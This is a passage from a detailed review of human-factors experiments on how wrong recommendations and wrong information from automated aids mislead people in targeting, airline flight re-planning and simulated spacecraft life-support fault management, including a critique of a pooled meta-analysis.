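The later experiment with the same task tested 100 people, so it gives a better estimate of the harm from a wrong recommendation. They did 50 trials by hand, 50 with a best-pairing aid that was always right, and 200 with one that was right 80% of the time. Averaged over the two groups of 50, the reported accuracy was 83.2% by hand, 93.8% with the perfect aid and about 88.8% with the imperfect one.

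These figures give an estimate of accuracy on the wrong trials. If people did as well on the imperfect aid's correct trials as they had with the perfect aid, then

*W* ≈ (88.8% − 0.80 × 93.8%) / 0.20 ≈ 69%.

That is about 15 points below the manual baseline and about 25 points below performance when the aid was right. The estimate would be higher if people did worse on trials where the aid was right once they had learned that it made mistakes. But their performance on those trials would have had to fall to about 90% to close the gap with the manual baseline.

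The shortfall was probably larger than it looks, because everyone worked by hand first and so had more practice by the time they received a wrong recommendation. The manual baseline might have been higher if the researchers had measured it last. The researchers also selected participants for their genes, so the averages may not match those of a typical group.

### Why the gap may depend on reliability

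Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the greater harm to performance at 80% reliability to a paradox of decision automation, in which people are more likely to over-rely on an imperfect aid the more reliable it is. Someone who sees four wrong recommendations in every ten soon learns to compare the distances, but may stop doing so after a long run of good recommendations.

A decision aid gives people a finished answer, which makes it easy to stop checking. With the information aid, they have to compare the pairings before choosing one, however much they trust the numbers. That comparison won't expose every false distance, but it keeps them looking at the alternatives and the map. Greater trust might therefore reduce checking much more with a decision aid.

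A simple model makes the argument more precise. Suppose people follow an aid without checking on a share *p* of trials and otherwise do as well as they would by hand. If following a wrong aid always produces a wrong choice, then

*W* = (1 − *p*)*M*, so *W* − *M* = −*pM*.

The extra harm from a decision aid is then (*p*<sub>decision</sub> − *p*<sub>information</sub>)*M*. It depends on how much more often people follow the decision aid without checking than the information aid, and it shrinks if lower reliability makes everyone check.

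With a manual baseline of 83%, the estimated shortfall of 15 points corresponds to people following the aid without checking it on about 18% of trials. Following it that often would raise accuracy only from 83% to about 86% on trials where the aid was correct, but people with the perfect aid reached almost 94%. Most of the benefit in this task must therefore have come in some other way, probably from people looking at the recommended pairing and recognising that it was right.

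Over-reliance explains why wrong decision aids did more harm at 80% reliability, but not why wrong information became harmful at 60%. If people trusted the less reliable information aid less, its errors should have misled them less. One possible reason is that people who know many of the distances are false have to check them against the map, and may not finish within the time limit.

Another possible explanation is statistical. An aid that is 60% reliable makes twice as many errors as one that is 80% reliable, so an experiment of the same length measures the effect of those errors more precisely. With 18 people and few wrong trials at 80%, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in performance from wrong information. The experiment found a drop only at 60%, but the effects at the two reliabilities may differ less than that result suggests.

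Related experiments give more support to the larger effect for decision aids than to any particular reliability threshold. McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman (2003) found a similar pattern when the targeting task lasted longer. Rovira, Zinni and Parasuraman (2002) found it when people did several tasks at once, and each error again hurt performance more when the aid was more reliable. Sarter and Schroeder found a disadvantage for recommendations at 70% reliability, and Crocoll and Coury found one at 96%. The tasks differ too much to put these results on a single curve, but the disadvantage is not limited to aids that are wrong very often.

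Attention cueing complicates the explanation, because it is an information aid whose harm also grew with its reliability. People missed more unexpected targets when the cues were always right. The results may differ because the targeting task required people with the information aid to keep comparing alternatives, whereas a soldier who has found the cued target has no obvious reason to keep searching. If so, the harm depends on whether the task still makes people look at the evidence, and a recommendation is only one of the things that can stop them from looking.

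The more reliable aid can do more harm per error and still do less harm overall. An aid that is 80% reliable makes half as many errors as one that is 60% reliable, so its total harm would be greater only if each error did more than twice as much damage.

### Showing the reasons behind a recommendation

In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) later tested whether extra information could reduce the harm from a wrong recommendation. Seventeen people redirected surveillance aircraft and other reconnaissance equipment at short notice. They worked by hand, with an aid that recommended a plan, or with an aid that also displayed the conditions affecting how good its recommendation was likely to be. The aids were 80% reliable.

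Correct recommendations improved surveillance coverage compared with working by hand. Wrong ones reduced performance, but displaying the context prevented some of the loss. This result is more encouraging than what Crocoll and Coury found when they displayed status information beside a recommendation.

The kind of information may explain the difference. Status information lets people work out the answer for themselves, but that takes effort that a recommendation seems to make unnecessary. Contextual information shows them when that effort is worthwhile, much as the confidence display did for McGuirl and Sarter's pilots. For example, a person who can see that a planning program relied on a six-hour-old weather report knows to check the plan before accepting it.

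The experiment shows that context made a decision aid safer, but not that it made the aid as safe as an information aid, because none of the aids tested supplied the context without a recommendation.

Making information available doesn't ensure that people use it. In the experiment with 100 people, participants could click a button to see the distances for the recommended pairing only. The group that did better with wrong advice clicked it more often, but even with those distances, people had to look at the map to discover that another pairing was closer.

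### Who is misled most

Working memory, the ability to hold several pieces of information in mind while using them, is important for comparing many options. *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), also by Rovira and colleagues, found that higher degrees of automation helped more when correct and did more harm when incorrect, especially among people with lower working memory. Those people also trusted the automation more.

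Both findings make sense if people with lower working memory find it harder to compare options. They would gain more from having an aid make the comparison, and would have more difficulty repeating it to check the result. Their extra trust could cause the errors, or it could result from finding the aid more useful. A correlation can't show which, and training people to be less trusting would help only if trust caused the errors.

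Other experiments have not found a consistent pattern. In one with older adults, higher degrees of automation helped more when correct but didn't do more harm when they failed, and working memory didn't change the effect of the degree of automation. In another, people with better working memory made more accurate decisions with an information aid, but not with a decision aid. An information aid leaves the comparison to the person, so people who find that comparison difficult may benefit less from the aid even when all its information is correct.

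## Flight re-planning: what a proposed route does to the search for a better one

In the targeting task, the options were already on the map and people had ten seconds to pick one. Much professional work is slower and more open-ended. An airline pilot who finds thunderstorms ahead can fly around them in many ways, and has to think of possible routes before comparing them. A program that proposes a route might therefore influence which other routes the pilot considers, as well as which one the pilot flies.

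Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot took part for about three hours, half of which was training, leaving roughly 20 minutes for each of four re-planning problems. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could record their reasoning as well as their choices.

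### Three versions of one planning tool

The pilots all used the same basic program. One screen displayed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and the other gave the turbulence, fuel use and arrival time for each route. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- In the drawing version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program worked out the best altitudes, the fuel and the arrival time.
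- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The proposal version had both of these tools, but it also displayed an alternative route at the start of each problem without being asked. This route avoided all the turbulence and precipitation in the forecast.

The drawing version is close to pure information automation. It recommended altitudes but let the pilot choose the route, and only calculated the cost of that route. The other two versions are decision automation.

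All three versions displayed the same weather, and none gave false information. Pilots with the drawing version had to find their own routes, so they serve as an approximate manual baseline for cases where the route proposed by the other versions was poor. The experiment can therefore show how much harm a poor recommendation does to people who also have good information, but not whether false information would do as much harm.

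### A gap between two storms

The third problem was the one with a poor proposed route. The flight had just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, and thunderstorms were scattered across a wide area. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000.

The program proposed an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. Storms in that region are volatile, and these two could have grown and merged. The program did not account for this risk because it treated the forecast as certain. A western route was safer, but some turbulence was forecast along it, so the program suggested it only to pilots who relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation.

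| | Drawing version | Request version | Proposal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Looked at the weather radar | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the same pilots by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is right, but it compares four pilots with one. If the designs made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for these choices.

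The figures for exploration are more surprising, and here the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Nine of the ten pilots who saw the unrequested proposal then worked out another kind of route. At least three of the four who accepted the proposal must therefore have already worked out an alternative, so they were not complacent in the usual sense of failing to check.

Several pilots reasoned in much the same way. They noted the proposed eastern route, produced a western one, and displayed the turbulence along it. They rejected the western route because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, then went back to the eastern route because they saw no other plausible option. Layton and colleagues conclude that these pilots accepted the eastern route by default, having rejected the western one on a single criterion without comparing the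 two as a whole.

That criterion also favoured the proposal. The program had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, so almost any alternative would look worse on a display of it. The real weakness of the eastern route was that the forecast might be wrong, and checking the route against the forecast would not reveal that.

The turbulence on the western route did not rule it out either. One pilot with the request version asked for a route, received the eastern one, and then drew a western one. He found moderate turbulence on it too, but raised the altitude of that part of the flight and chose the western route.

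Pilots can also choose a poor route without any proposal. The only pilot with the drawing version who chose the eastern route planned it leg by leg, each time picking the next leg that looked clearer of storms, and never compared east with west overall. So pilots already had the habit of judging routes on one feature, and the proposal gave pilots with that habit a poor route to fall back on.

### How poor was the eastern route?

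Judging a route, like judging a medical treatment, means weighing benefits against risks, so one could object that the pilots who flew east simply weighed fuel, time, comfort and safety differently from the researchers.

The fourth problem gives the objection some support. A single storm near Dallas lay on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Passing north of it saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting slowly north. A third of the pilots went south for safety. The proposal version displayed the northern route, and seven of its ten users took it, compared with five of ten in each of the other groups. That difference could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues accept that people's preferences differ in such cases and that nobody can say objectively who is right.

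The researchers had better grounds for calling the eastern route poor in the Cheyenne problem. They chose the problem before the experiment because they knew the program did not account for uncertainty, and they predicted that some pilots would accept a questionable route from it. The weather came from real records. Nine of the ten pilots who had to draw their own routes chose a different one. Two pilots who chose the eastern route, one with the drawing version and one with the proposal version, said at the debriefing that they preferred the western one, so their choices were poor by their own standards too.

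The evidence that the eastern route was a poor choice is less firm than a stall in a simulator. The researchers report no independent panel of experts to judge the routes, and a debriefing can hint at the expected answer. Avoiding the eastern route didn't guarantee a good choice, either. One pilot with the drawing version flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. A record of what the storms did next wouldn't show whether the eastern route was a mistake, since a risky route can turn out well. It would have been a better test to have dispatchers rank the routes without knowing which one the program had proposed. The eastern route was very probably a mistake, but the experiment doesn't show how serious a mistake it was.

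### What pilots notice when they draw a route

The first problem gives clearer evidence that a proposal changes how people plan, and this evidence doesn't depend on judging any route to be poor. A line of storms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots decided to pass north of it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the program, 18 took the suggested route. Of the ten who used the drawing version, only two drew that route, and six stayed farther from the storms.

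The think-aloud records suggest why. Pilots who drew their own route had to decide partway along whether to turn towards the destination or continue north for another leg. They zoomed in on the map to decide, and could see that the earlier turn passed close to the forecast storms. Some then wondered what would happen if the storms moved farther north than forecast. Most pilots who were given a finished route looked at it on a map of the whole country and concluded that it was fine.

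So drawing the route made pilots look closely at where a wrong forecast would matter most. A proposed route removed that step, even though the same map was available to everyone. Four pilots with the drawing version also worked out a southern route in detail, while none of the other 20 did.

The researchers had made the same oversight. They had predicted that proposals would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they didn't realize this would matter in the first problem until they saw the results. They argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for what happened, because a designer can't tell from it which part of the planning the tool has displaced.

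In the Portland problem, the program's route largely replaced the pilots' own search, as in ordinary automation bias. In the Cheyenne problem, pilots who saw the proposed route searched more than the others, and some still chose it. A designer who measured only how many alternatives people explored would have concluded that the proposal was harmful in the Portland problem and helpful in the Cheyenne problem.

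### What a good proposal was worth

Drawing every route by hand also had drawbacks. In the second problem, on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, pilots could pass either north or south of a line of storms. The southern route looked clearer but had headwinds, while the northern route had tailwinds. All ten pilots with the proposal version went north, as did nine of the ten with the request version. Four of the ten with the drawing version went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group never displayed the winds.

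Compared with the drawing version, the unrequested proposal therefore led four more pilots in ten to the better route in the Oakland problem, and three more in ten to the poor route in the Cheyenne problem. Counted this way, the benefit slightly exceeds the harm, but a little wasted fuel is far less serious than flying between two severe storms. Suppose that the poor choice was ten times as bad. If *q* is the share of proposals that are poor, the benefit and the harm balance when

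0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.3 × 10*q*, so *q* ≈ 12%.

If more than about 12% of the program's proposals are poor, pilots would do better drawing their own routes. This figure only illustrates the trade-off, because the factor of ten is invented and each rate comes from a single problem with ten pilots per group.

The order of the problems may also have affected how much harm the poor proposal did. Every pilot worked through the problems in the same order, so those with the proposal version had already seen two sound proposals, and nearly all had accepted both, before the poor one appeared. A poor proposal in the first problem might have misled fewer of them.

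### Does it matter when the proposal arrives?

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, combined the results for the 30 pilots with those for 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. They conclude that a recommendation that appears early in a person's thinking can affect how they assess the situation and evaluate alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

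The results for pilots show the influence of a proposal more clearly than the importance of its timing. In the Portland problem, pilots who asked for a route took the program's suggestion as often as those who received one without asking (nine of ten in each group). In the Cheyenne problem, three of the ten pilots with the request version chose the eastern route, nearly as many as with the proposal version, and they explored less. Having pilots ask for a recommendation may be a poor safeguard, perhaps because a route that meets limits they have set feels like their own.

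Even that comparison is rough, because pilots with the request version decided when to ask and what limits to set, and those who allowed light turbulence and precipitation would have received the western route. If only half the group saw the eastern route as a suggestion, the three who chose it could mean a higher acceptance rate than four in ten. A direct test of timing would give every pilot the same poor route, half before they started planning and half after they had drawn their own.

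A later proposal may do less damage, because by then the pilot has looked closely at at least one part of the map and has their own route to compare with the program's. But people can grow attached to a poor plan of their own and reject a better one. A program that improves a plan the user has already made, as some language-model assistants do, might keep the plan's faults.

Layton and colleagues suggest the program could display the best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warn that pilots might still fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. The routes should probably appear unranked, since a wrong ranking misled people in the targeting task. The researchers also suggest a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm, which would address the weakness of the eastern route.

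Proposals can also broaden a search. An article in the magazine Aerospace America describes Flyways, a program that suggests routes to airline dispatchers, often ones they might not otherwise have considered. When a dispatcher rejects a suggestion, the program prompts the dispatcher for a reason and learns from the answer. In the Cheyenne problem, pilots could have explained why they rejected the western route more easily than why the eastern one was safe. Asking for a reason when they accepted a route, rather than when they rejected one, might therefore have done more to expose the mistake.

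## Simulated life support: a wrong diagnosis misled as many people as a wrong recommendation

The strongest evidence against the claim that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information comes from an experiment by Manzey and colleagues. They used faults like a blocked valve, which only one repair will fix, so there was less room for disagreement than in a pilot's choice of route around a storm. Three groups had equally reliable aids, and all three aids gave the same false diagnosis of the same fault. About as many people followed the diagnosis when the aid only named the fault as when it also recommended what to do.

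### Nine faults and a menu of repairs

The AutoCAMS task simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically regulates the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. A red alarm then comes on and a clock starts. The operator must identify which of nine possible faults has occurred and choose the right repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected gas by hand. If the repair order is wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator must keep controlling the gas until the right repair is complete.

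The readings needed to identify a fault are hidden until the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, and each stays open for ten seconds. Most faults take two to four readings to identify. The hardest also require the operator to change a setting and watch what happens, because two different faults can produce the same readings. Operators also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

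Hiding the readings makes the task somewhat artificial, but it lets the researchers record exactly what each person looked at before deciding. In the icing experiment, nobody could tell whether a pilot who followed a wrong display had noticed the shaking in the controls.

The participants were 56 engineering students, who trained for a session of four and a half hours and passed a test on the faults and their remedies. The researchers randomly assigned 14 to work without an aid and 14 to each of three aids:

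- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left the response to the operator.
- The advice aid named the fault and listed the actions to take, which the operator then carried out.
- The acting aid named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out once the operator approved.

The diagnosis aid is information automation, and the other two are decision automation. The experimenters told everyone with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

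### Who followed the false diagnosis

| | No aid | Diagnosis aid | Advice aid | Acting aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong repair for the misdiagnosed fault | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 7 of 14 (50.0%) | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |
| Shortfall against the manual baseline | – | −36 points | −43 points | −29 points |

The differences among the three aids were not statistically significant. They didn't follow the expected order either, since the aid that took over the most work misled the fewest people.

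The right-to-wrong drop and the shortfall rank the aids in the same order here, because *R* was close to 100% for all three aided groups. Each group chose the right repair almost every time the aid was correct.

The false diagnosis clearly did harm overall. It misled 18 of the 42 people with an aid, while only one of the 14 without an aid got the fault wrong. If having an aid made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 2% of experiments. The evidence is weaker for the diagnosis aid taken alone: chance would produce a split as uneven as six against one about 8% of the time. (The aids were still worth having, because they were right about the other 18 faults, and unaided people got roughly one fault in eleven wrong.)

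### What 14 people per group can rule out

The advice aid misled 7 of its 14 users, but in so small a sample, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 77% (95% confidence interval).

The difference between two such groups is just as uncertain. The advice aid misled 7 percentage points more people than the diagnosis aid, with an interval from about 27 points fewer to 39 points more. If the diagnosis aid truly misled 43% of people, the advice aid would have had to mislead about 90% for an ordinary test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

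Combining the results for the two decision aids helps a little. Together they misled 12 of 28 people, or 42.9%, the same rate as the diagnosis aid. But the true difference between the two kinds of aid could plausibly be almost 30 points in either direction. In the icing experiment, the gap in stall rates between the two displays could be at most 22 points, which is within that range, so the two experiments may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

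So it's unlikely that wrong recommendations did far more harm than wrong diagnoses in this task, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference. The data on checking provide a more sensitive test, because they cover 18 correctly diagnosed faults per person instead of a single wrongly diagnosed one.

People with the advice aid did not open fewer readings than people with the diagnosis aid, which suggests that getting a recommendation did not make them stop checking. All three groups kept opening most of the readings they needed, about 93.5% on average. People gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, and the kind of aid made no difference to this.

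The acting aid did reduce one kind of checking. On the hardest faults, its users opened the necessary readings but tended not to change the settings, which would have let them tell two similar faults apart. They also sent the right repair order sooner, after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with 28.3 for users of the diagnosis aid and 28.5 for users of the advice aid. The acting aid's users never had to carry out the steps that followed a repair order, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that this habit of not acting carried over into checking. On this evidence, having a machine carry out the actions discouraged checking, but adding a list of recommended actions to the diagnosis did not.

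### When the diagnosis settles the repair

The recommendation most likely made so little difference because the diagnosis had already determined the repair. Each fault had one correct repair order, and the students had learned how to deal with every fault. A student who believed that a valve was blocked did not have to decide what to repair. A false diagnosis therefore led to the same wrong order from the menu, whether or not a list of actions appeared beneath it.

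The results when the aids were right support this explanation. People with the diagnosis aid had to choose the repair themselves, and they chose correctly almost every time. Mistakes in turning a diagnosis into an action may have made the status display look safer in the icing experiment, but people made almost none here.

Unlike the diagnosis, the advice aid's list explained how to control the gas during the repair, but this doesn't seem to have helped much. Oxygen was out of range for an average of 137.6 seconds with the advice aid and 142.5 seconds with the diagnosis aid. The average was 103.1 seconds with the acting aid, which controlled the gas itself. Since correct recommendations added so little to the diagnosis, there is little reason to expect wrong ones to add much harm.

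The count of people misled also covers only the repair order, so it would leave out anyone who followed poor advice on controlling the oxygen but still ordered the right repair. The experiment therefore tested the recommendation on the one decision where it added nothing.

That limits how far the result applies to other tasks. It applies well to a diagnosis such as sepsis, which has a standard treatment, but less well to targeting, where people who knew the distances still had to compare 18 pairings, or to flight planning, where the same weather allowed many routes. An experimenter could extend the test by adding faults with two possible repairs, such as a quick patch and a full replacement, and making the right choice depend on how much oxygen was left. People given a false diagnosis would then still have to choose between repairs, and a recommendation could push people towards the worse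 one.

This result is a reason for designers not to treat "information only" as a safety feature. Removing the recommendation from the screen changes very little if users know the standard response to each diagnosis, because they will supply it themselves.

### Three ways to follow a wrong aid

The warning to check the aid protected people less than one might hope. Of the 18 who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the error and still ordered the wrong repair. The other seven had not opened all of those readings.

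The people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than those who missed it, but did not open significantly more readings. While the aid was right, both groups had spent about the same time per reading. When the readings contradicted the diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while the others continued at their usual pace.

From this, Manzey and colleagues distinguish three routes to a commission error:

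- *Incomplete checking:* the person doesn't look at all the evidence needed to test the aid's output.
- *Discounting:* the person notices evidence against the output but decides to trust the aid anyway.
- *Looking without registering:* the person looks at the contrary evidence but doesn't take in what it shows.

The researchers suspected that most of the 11 had looked at the readings without noticing that they contradicted the diagnosis. Anyone who noticed would presumably have slowed down, at least briefly, to decide whether to believe the aid. Poor understanding seemed an unlikely explanation, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was unambiguous.

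The timing alone doesn't show which route people took, though. A person could notice an odd reading and dismiss it in a second. Catching the error could also have caused the longer looks, since someone who has seen a contradiction will naturally study the next reading more carefully. The researchers also needed to know what people thought they had seen.

Their second experiment involved 88 engineering students, all using the acting aid. When a student accepted or rejected the final, false diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain how they sorted the errors. Among people who had opened every necessary reading, they counted those who could report the contradiction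 as discounting it, and those who couldn't report what they had seen as looking without registering it.

Eleven students followed the false diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen, and one knew about all the contrary evidence but couldn't clearly explain why he had ignored it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had opened.

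Three of the four people who misreported the evidence said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it was much lower. The flow would have been standard if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may have seen what the diagnosis led them to expect, or they may have taken in very little and worked out afterwards what the reading must have been. Asking them after the decision can't show which happened, but in both cases they used the diagnosis in place of the evidence that was supposed to test it.

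A diagnosis can easily produce this error, which matters when comparing information with recommendations. An operator who reads "The nitrogen valve is stuck" knows what the flow meter ought to show, but one who is told only to order a certain repair must first work backwards to the fault. Diagnoses may do more than recommendations to shape what people see when they look, while recommendations may do more to discourage them from looking. Comparing the AutoCAMS aids can't test this, because all three displayed a diagnosis.

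The log also shows that 11 of the 18 people misled in the first AutoCAMS experiment did not fit the simple model of the targeting task, which assumed that people either follow an aid without checking it or check it and do as well as they would by hand. The 18% of targeting trials on which people seemed to follow the aid unchecked may therefore include some on which they did look at the map. Making checking easier would not by itself help people who check and are still misled.

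### What one earlier mistake teaches

The second experiment also tested whether students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to follow a later false diagnosis. The aid gave half the students a false diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

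| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier false diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier false diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One earlier failure significantly reduced the share of people misled, from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to make people less careful. With only 11 errors, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect, and a two-hour session is weak evidence of what years of reliable service would do.

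Students who saw the aid fail early rated it as much less trustworthy, and their ratings then rose slowly as it gave correct diagnoses. But they kept checking even as their trust recovered. Over the whole session they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. A survey of people's trust in an aid may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

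The students also learned about their mistakes unusually fast, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair. A doctor who accepts a false diagnosis may not find out for days, if ever, and so may miss the lesson that protected the students.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 students on an earlier version of the task with an aid that supplied a diagnosis and a list of actions. During training, one group saw the aid miss two faults out of ten, while the other was only told that it could fail. When the aid first missed a fault after training, 80% of the group that had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of the group that had seen misses.

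Seeing the aid miss faults did not protect people from following a false diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed one at the end of the session, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. Those who had seen the aid miss faults had apparently learned to distrust the alarm but not the diagnosis that came with it. If people judge each function of an aid separately, seeing it give a false diagnosis might not teach them to question its recommendations either.

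The 74% came from an aid very similar to the advice aid, which misled 50% of its users in the later experiment. The acting aid misled 36% of its users in that experiment and about 20% of those in the second experiment who had not seen it fail. These rates vary more between experiments than between kinds of aid within one experiment, so training and the particular fault may matter more than whether the aid adds a recommendation. With groups this small, though, some of the variation must be chance.

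### Tired people checked more

A later AutoCAMS experiment from the same laboratory found that tired operators relied less on an aid than rested ones did. Its 32 engineering students used either a diagnosis aid or an acting aid. Each student worked one session by day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave a false diagnosis only near the end of the second session, so half the students were rested when they encountered it and half were short of sleep.

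Seven of the 16 rested students followed the false diagnosis, but only one of the 16 sleep-deprived students did. The kind of aid again made no significant difference, although only 16 people used each one. This adds a little to the evidence that a recommendation makes no difference when the diagnosis determines the repair.

The sleep-deprived students seem to have protected themselves by checking more. When the aid was right, students opened 97% of the necessary readings at night, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer to decide. The extra checking took more effort and slowed their responses to the connection icon. Perhaps they knew they were likely to make mistakes and compensated, or perhaps checking helped them stay awake. Either effect might fade over weeks of night shifts.

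Most of the errors in this experiment seem to have come from incomplete checking. The rested students who followed the false diagnosis had opened, on average, only 61.5% of the necessary readings for that fault, whereas those who rejected it had opened them all. In the first experiment, most of the people misled had opened everything. The mix of causes evidently varies even between similar groups of students doing nearly the same task, so a remedy for one cause may not prevent most errors.

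### When the aid was taken away

In the last block of the first experiment, people worked by hand again. Those who had used the diagnosis aid or the advice aid kept the oxygen within its limits better than they had in the first block, before they had an aid. Those who had used the acting aid did slightly worse than they had in the first block.

This is a plausible but weak sign of fading skill. The group with the acting aid differed significantly only when the researchers compared it with the other two aided groups combined. Combining them was reasonable because people in both groups had kept controlling the gas themselves, but the comparison rests on one measure and a few hours of work.

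The loss was also limited to the tasks the machine had taken over. All three aided groups identified faults faster in the last block than in the first, and about as accurately. Two hours of relying on the aid's diagnoses had not noticeably damaged their ability to diagnose faults without it, perhaps because they had continued to check the readings. Yet many of these people had just followed a false diagnosis of a fault that almost everyone in the unaided group identified. This pattern is what the comparison of wrong and missing advice by Wickens and colleagues would suggest.

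The acting aid misled the fewest people but left its users least able to control the oxygen by hand, though neither difference is well established. A pooled analysis that measures failure by performance after the aid has gone would include the acting aid's weakness but leave out the harm that all three aids did when they were wrong.

An older experiment on an earlier version of the task suggests that a highly automated aid can encourage checking. In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) compared a computerised guide to fault-finding, an aid that gave a diagnosis and advice on recovery, and an aid that also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. When the aids failed completely, on 10% of the trials, fault-finding slowed more for people who had been using the advisory aid than for those who had been using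 the most automated one. The researchers proposed that operators who didn't have to carry out the recovery used the time to examine the fault.

Manzey and colleagues urge caution about this result, partly because practice effects were strong and partly because the most automated aid gave users a fixed interval for a veto. Those users had to wait whether they checked or not, so checking did not delay them. In the later experiment, users of the acting aid could approve a diagnosis at once, and they approved it sooner and skipped the most laborious checks. The difference suggests that a compulsory pause before an aid acts might encourage people to check it, but these two experiments can't confirm this because they also differ in other ways.

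The aids in the older experiment also failed by stopping, not by giving a false diagnosis. The extra checking left people better prepared to take over, but it may not have protected them from a wrong diagnosis. In the later experiment, eleven people were misled even though they had opened every reading they needed.

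## The pooled evidence and later tests

Groups of nine or 14 people are too small to settle whether adding a recommendation makes a wrong aid more harmful, but pooling small experiments can reveal a pattern that none could show alone. Four researchers, two of whom also worked on the AutoCAMS experiments, pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when an aid goes from analysing information to choosing an action, and called this step a critical boundary.

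The boundary also separates information automation from decision automation, which makes the result look like much stronger evidence than it is for the claim that wrong recommendations do more harm. The figure behind the result comes from only two experiments, and neither shows that adding a recommendation to a diagnosis made people perform worse. The figure also measures performance after people lose the aid, not when the aid gives wrong output.

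### How the researchers ranked aids and results

The 18 experiments covered tasks from air traffic control to repairing a simulated spacecraft, so the researchers needed a common scale. They ranked the aids in each experiment by degree of automation, with working by hand at zero. Manzey and colleagues credit the idea of degree of automation to a 2010 paper by Wickens, Li and others. An aid ranks higher if it does more of the work within a stage or reaches a later stage. For example, an alarm that names the problem ranks above one that only signals that something is wrong, and an alarm that names the problem and advises a response ranks higher still.

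These rules can't rank every pair of aids. For example, a program that gives one firm diagnosis does more at the analysis stage than a program that lists several possible treatments, but the second reaches a later stage. None of the 18 experiments compared aids like these.

The researchers also ranked the aids, because the original papers rarely reported the effect sizes that a meta-analysis normally averages. They ranked one aid above another if its users did significantly better, and otherwise counted the two as tied. A tiny but significant difference therefore counts as much as a huge one, while a large difference in a small experiment may count as a tie. The researchers acknowledge that this coarse coding may have led them to underestimate some trends.

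### One value worked out by hand

For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposite, to +1, when they are the same. The calculation takes the aids two at a time. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated aid had the better result, *D* the number in which it had the worse result, *N* the total number of pairs, and *T* the number of pairs with tied results. If no two aids have the same degree of automation, then

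τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*(*N* − *T*)).

The original AutoCAMS experiment makes a good example. After the experimenters withdrew the aids, people who had used the acting aid controlled the oxygen worse than those who had used the diagnosis aid or the advice aid. The diagnosis and advice groups count as tied. Three aids make three pairs, so *N* = 3, *C* = 0, *D* = 2 and *T* = 1:

τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82,

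which is the value in the meta-analysis.

Here, performance declined only between the advice aid and the acting aid, although a tau of −0.82 could be read as a steady decline as automation increased. Tau would also have been −0.82 if performance had dropped between the diagnosis aid and the advice aid and then stayed level. It can therefore show that more automation tends to go with worse performance, but not which added function is responsible.

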